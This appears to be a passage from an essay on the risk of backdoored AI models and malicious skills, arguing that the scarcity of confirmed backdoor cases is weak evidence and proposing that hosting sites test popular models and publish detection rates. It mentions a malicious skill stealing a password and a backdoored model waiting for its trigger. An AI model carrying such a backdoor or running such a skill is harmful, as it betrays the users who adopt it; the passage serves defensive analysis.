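But a lack of confirmed cases could also mean that attackers haven't bothered to plant backdoors, rather than that they are hiding them successfully. A malicious skill can steal a password immediately, whereas someone who publishes a backdoored model has to persuade people to adopt it and then wait for the trigger.

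The lack of known cases would be stronger evidence against backdoors if hosting sites regularly tested their most popular models for backdoors and published the results, including how often the tests caught backdoors planted to check the tests. Even then, it would be evidence only against the kinds of backdoor those tests can detect.
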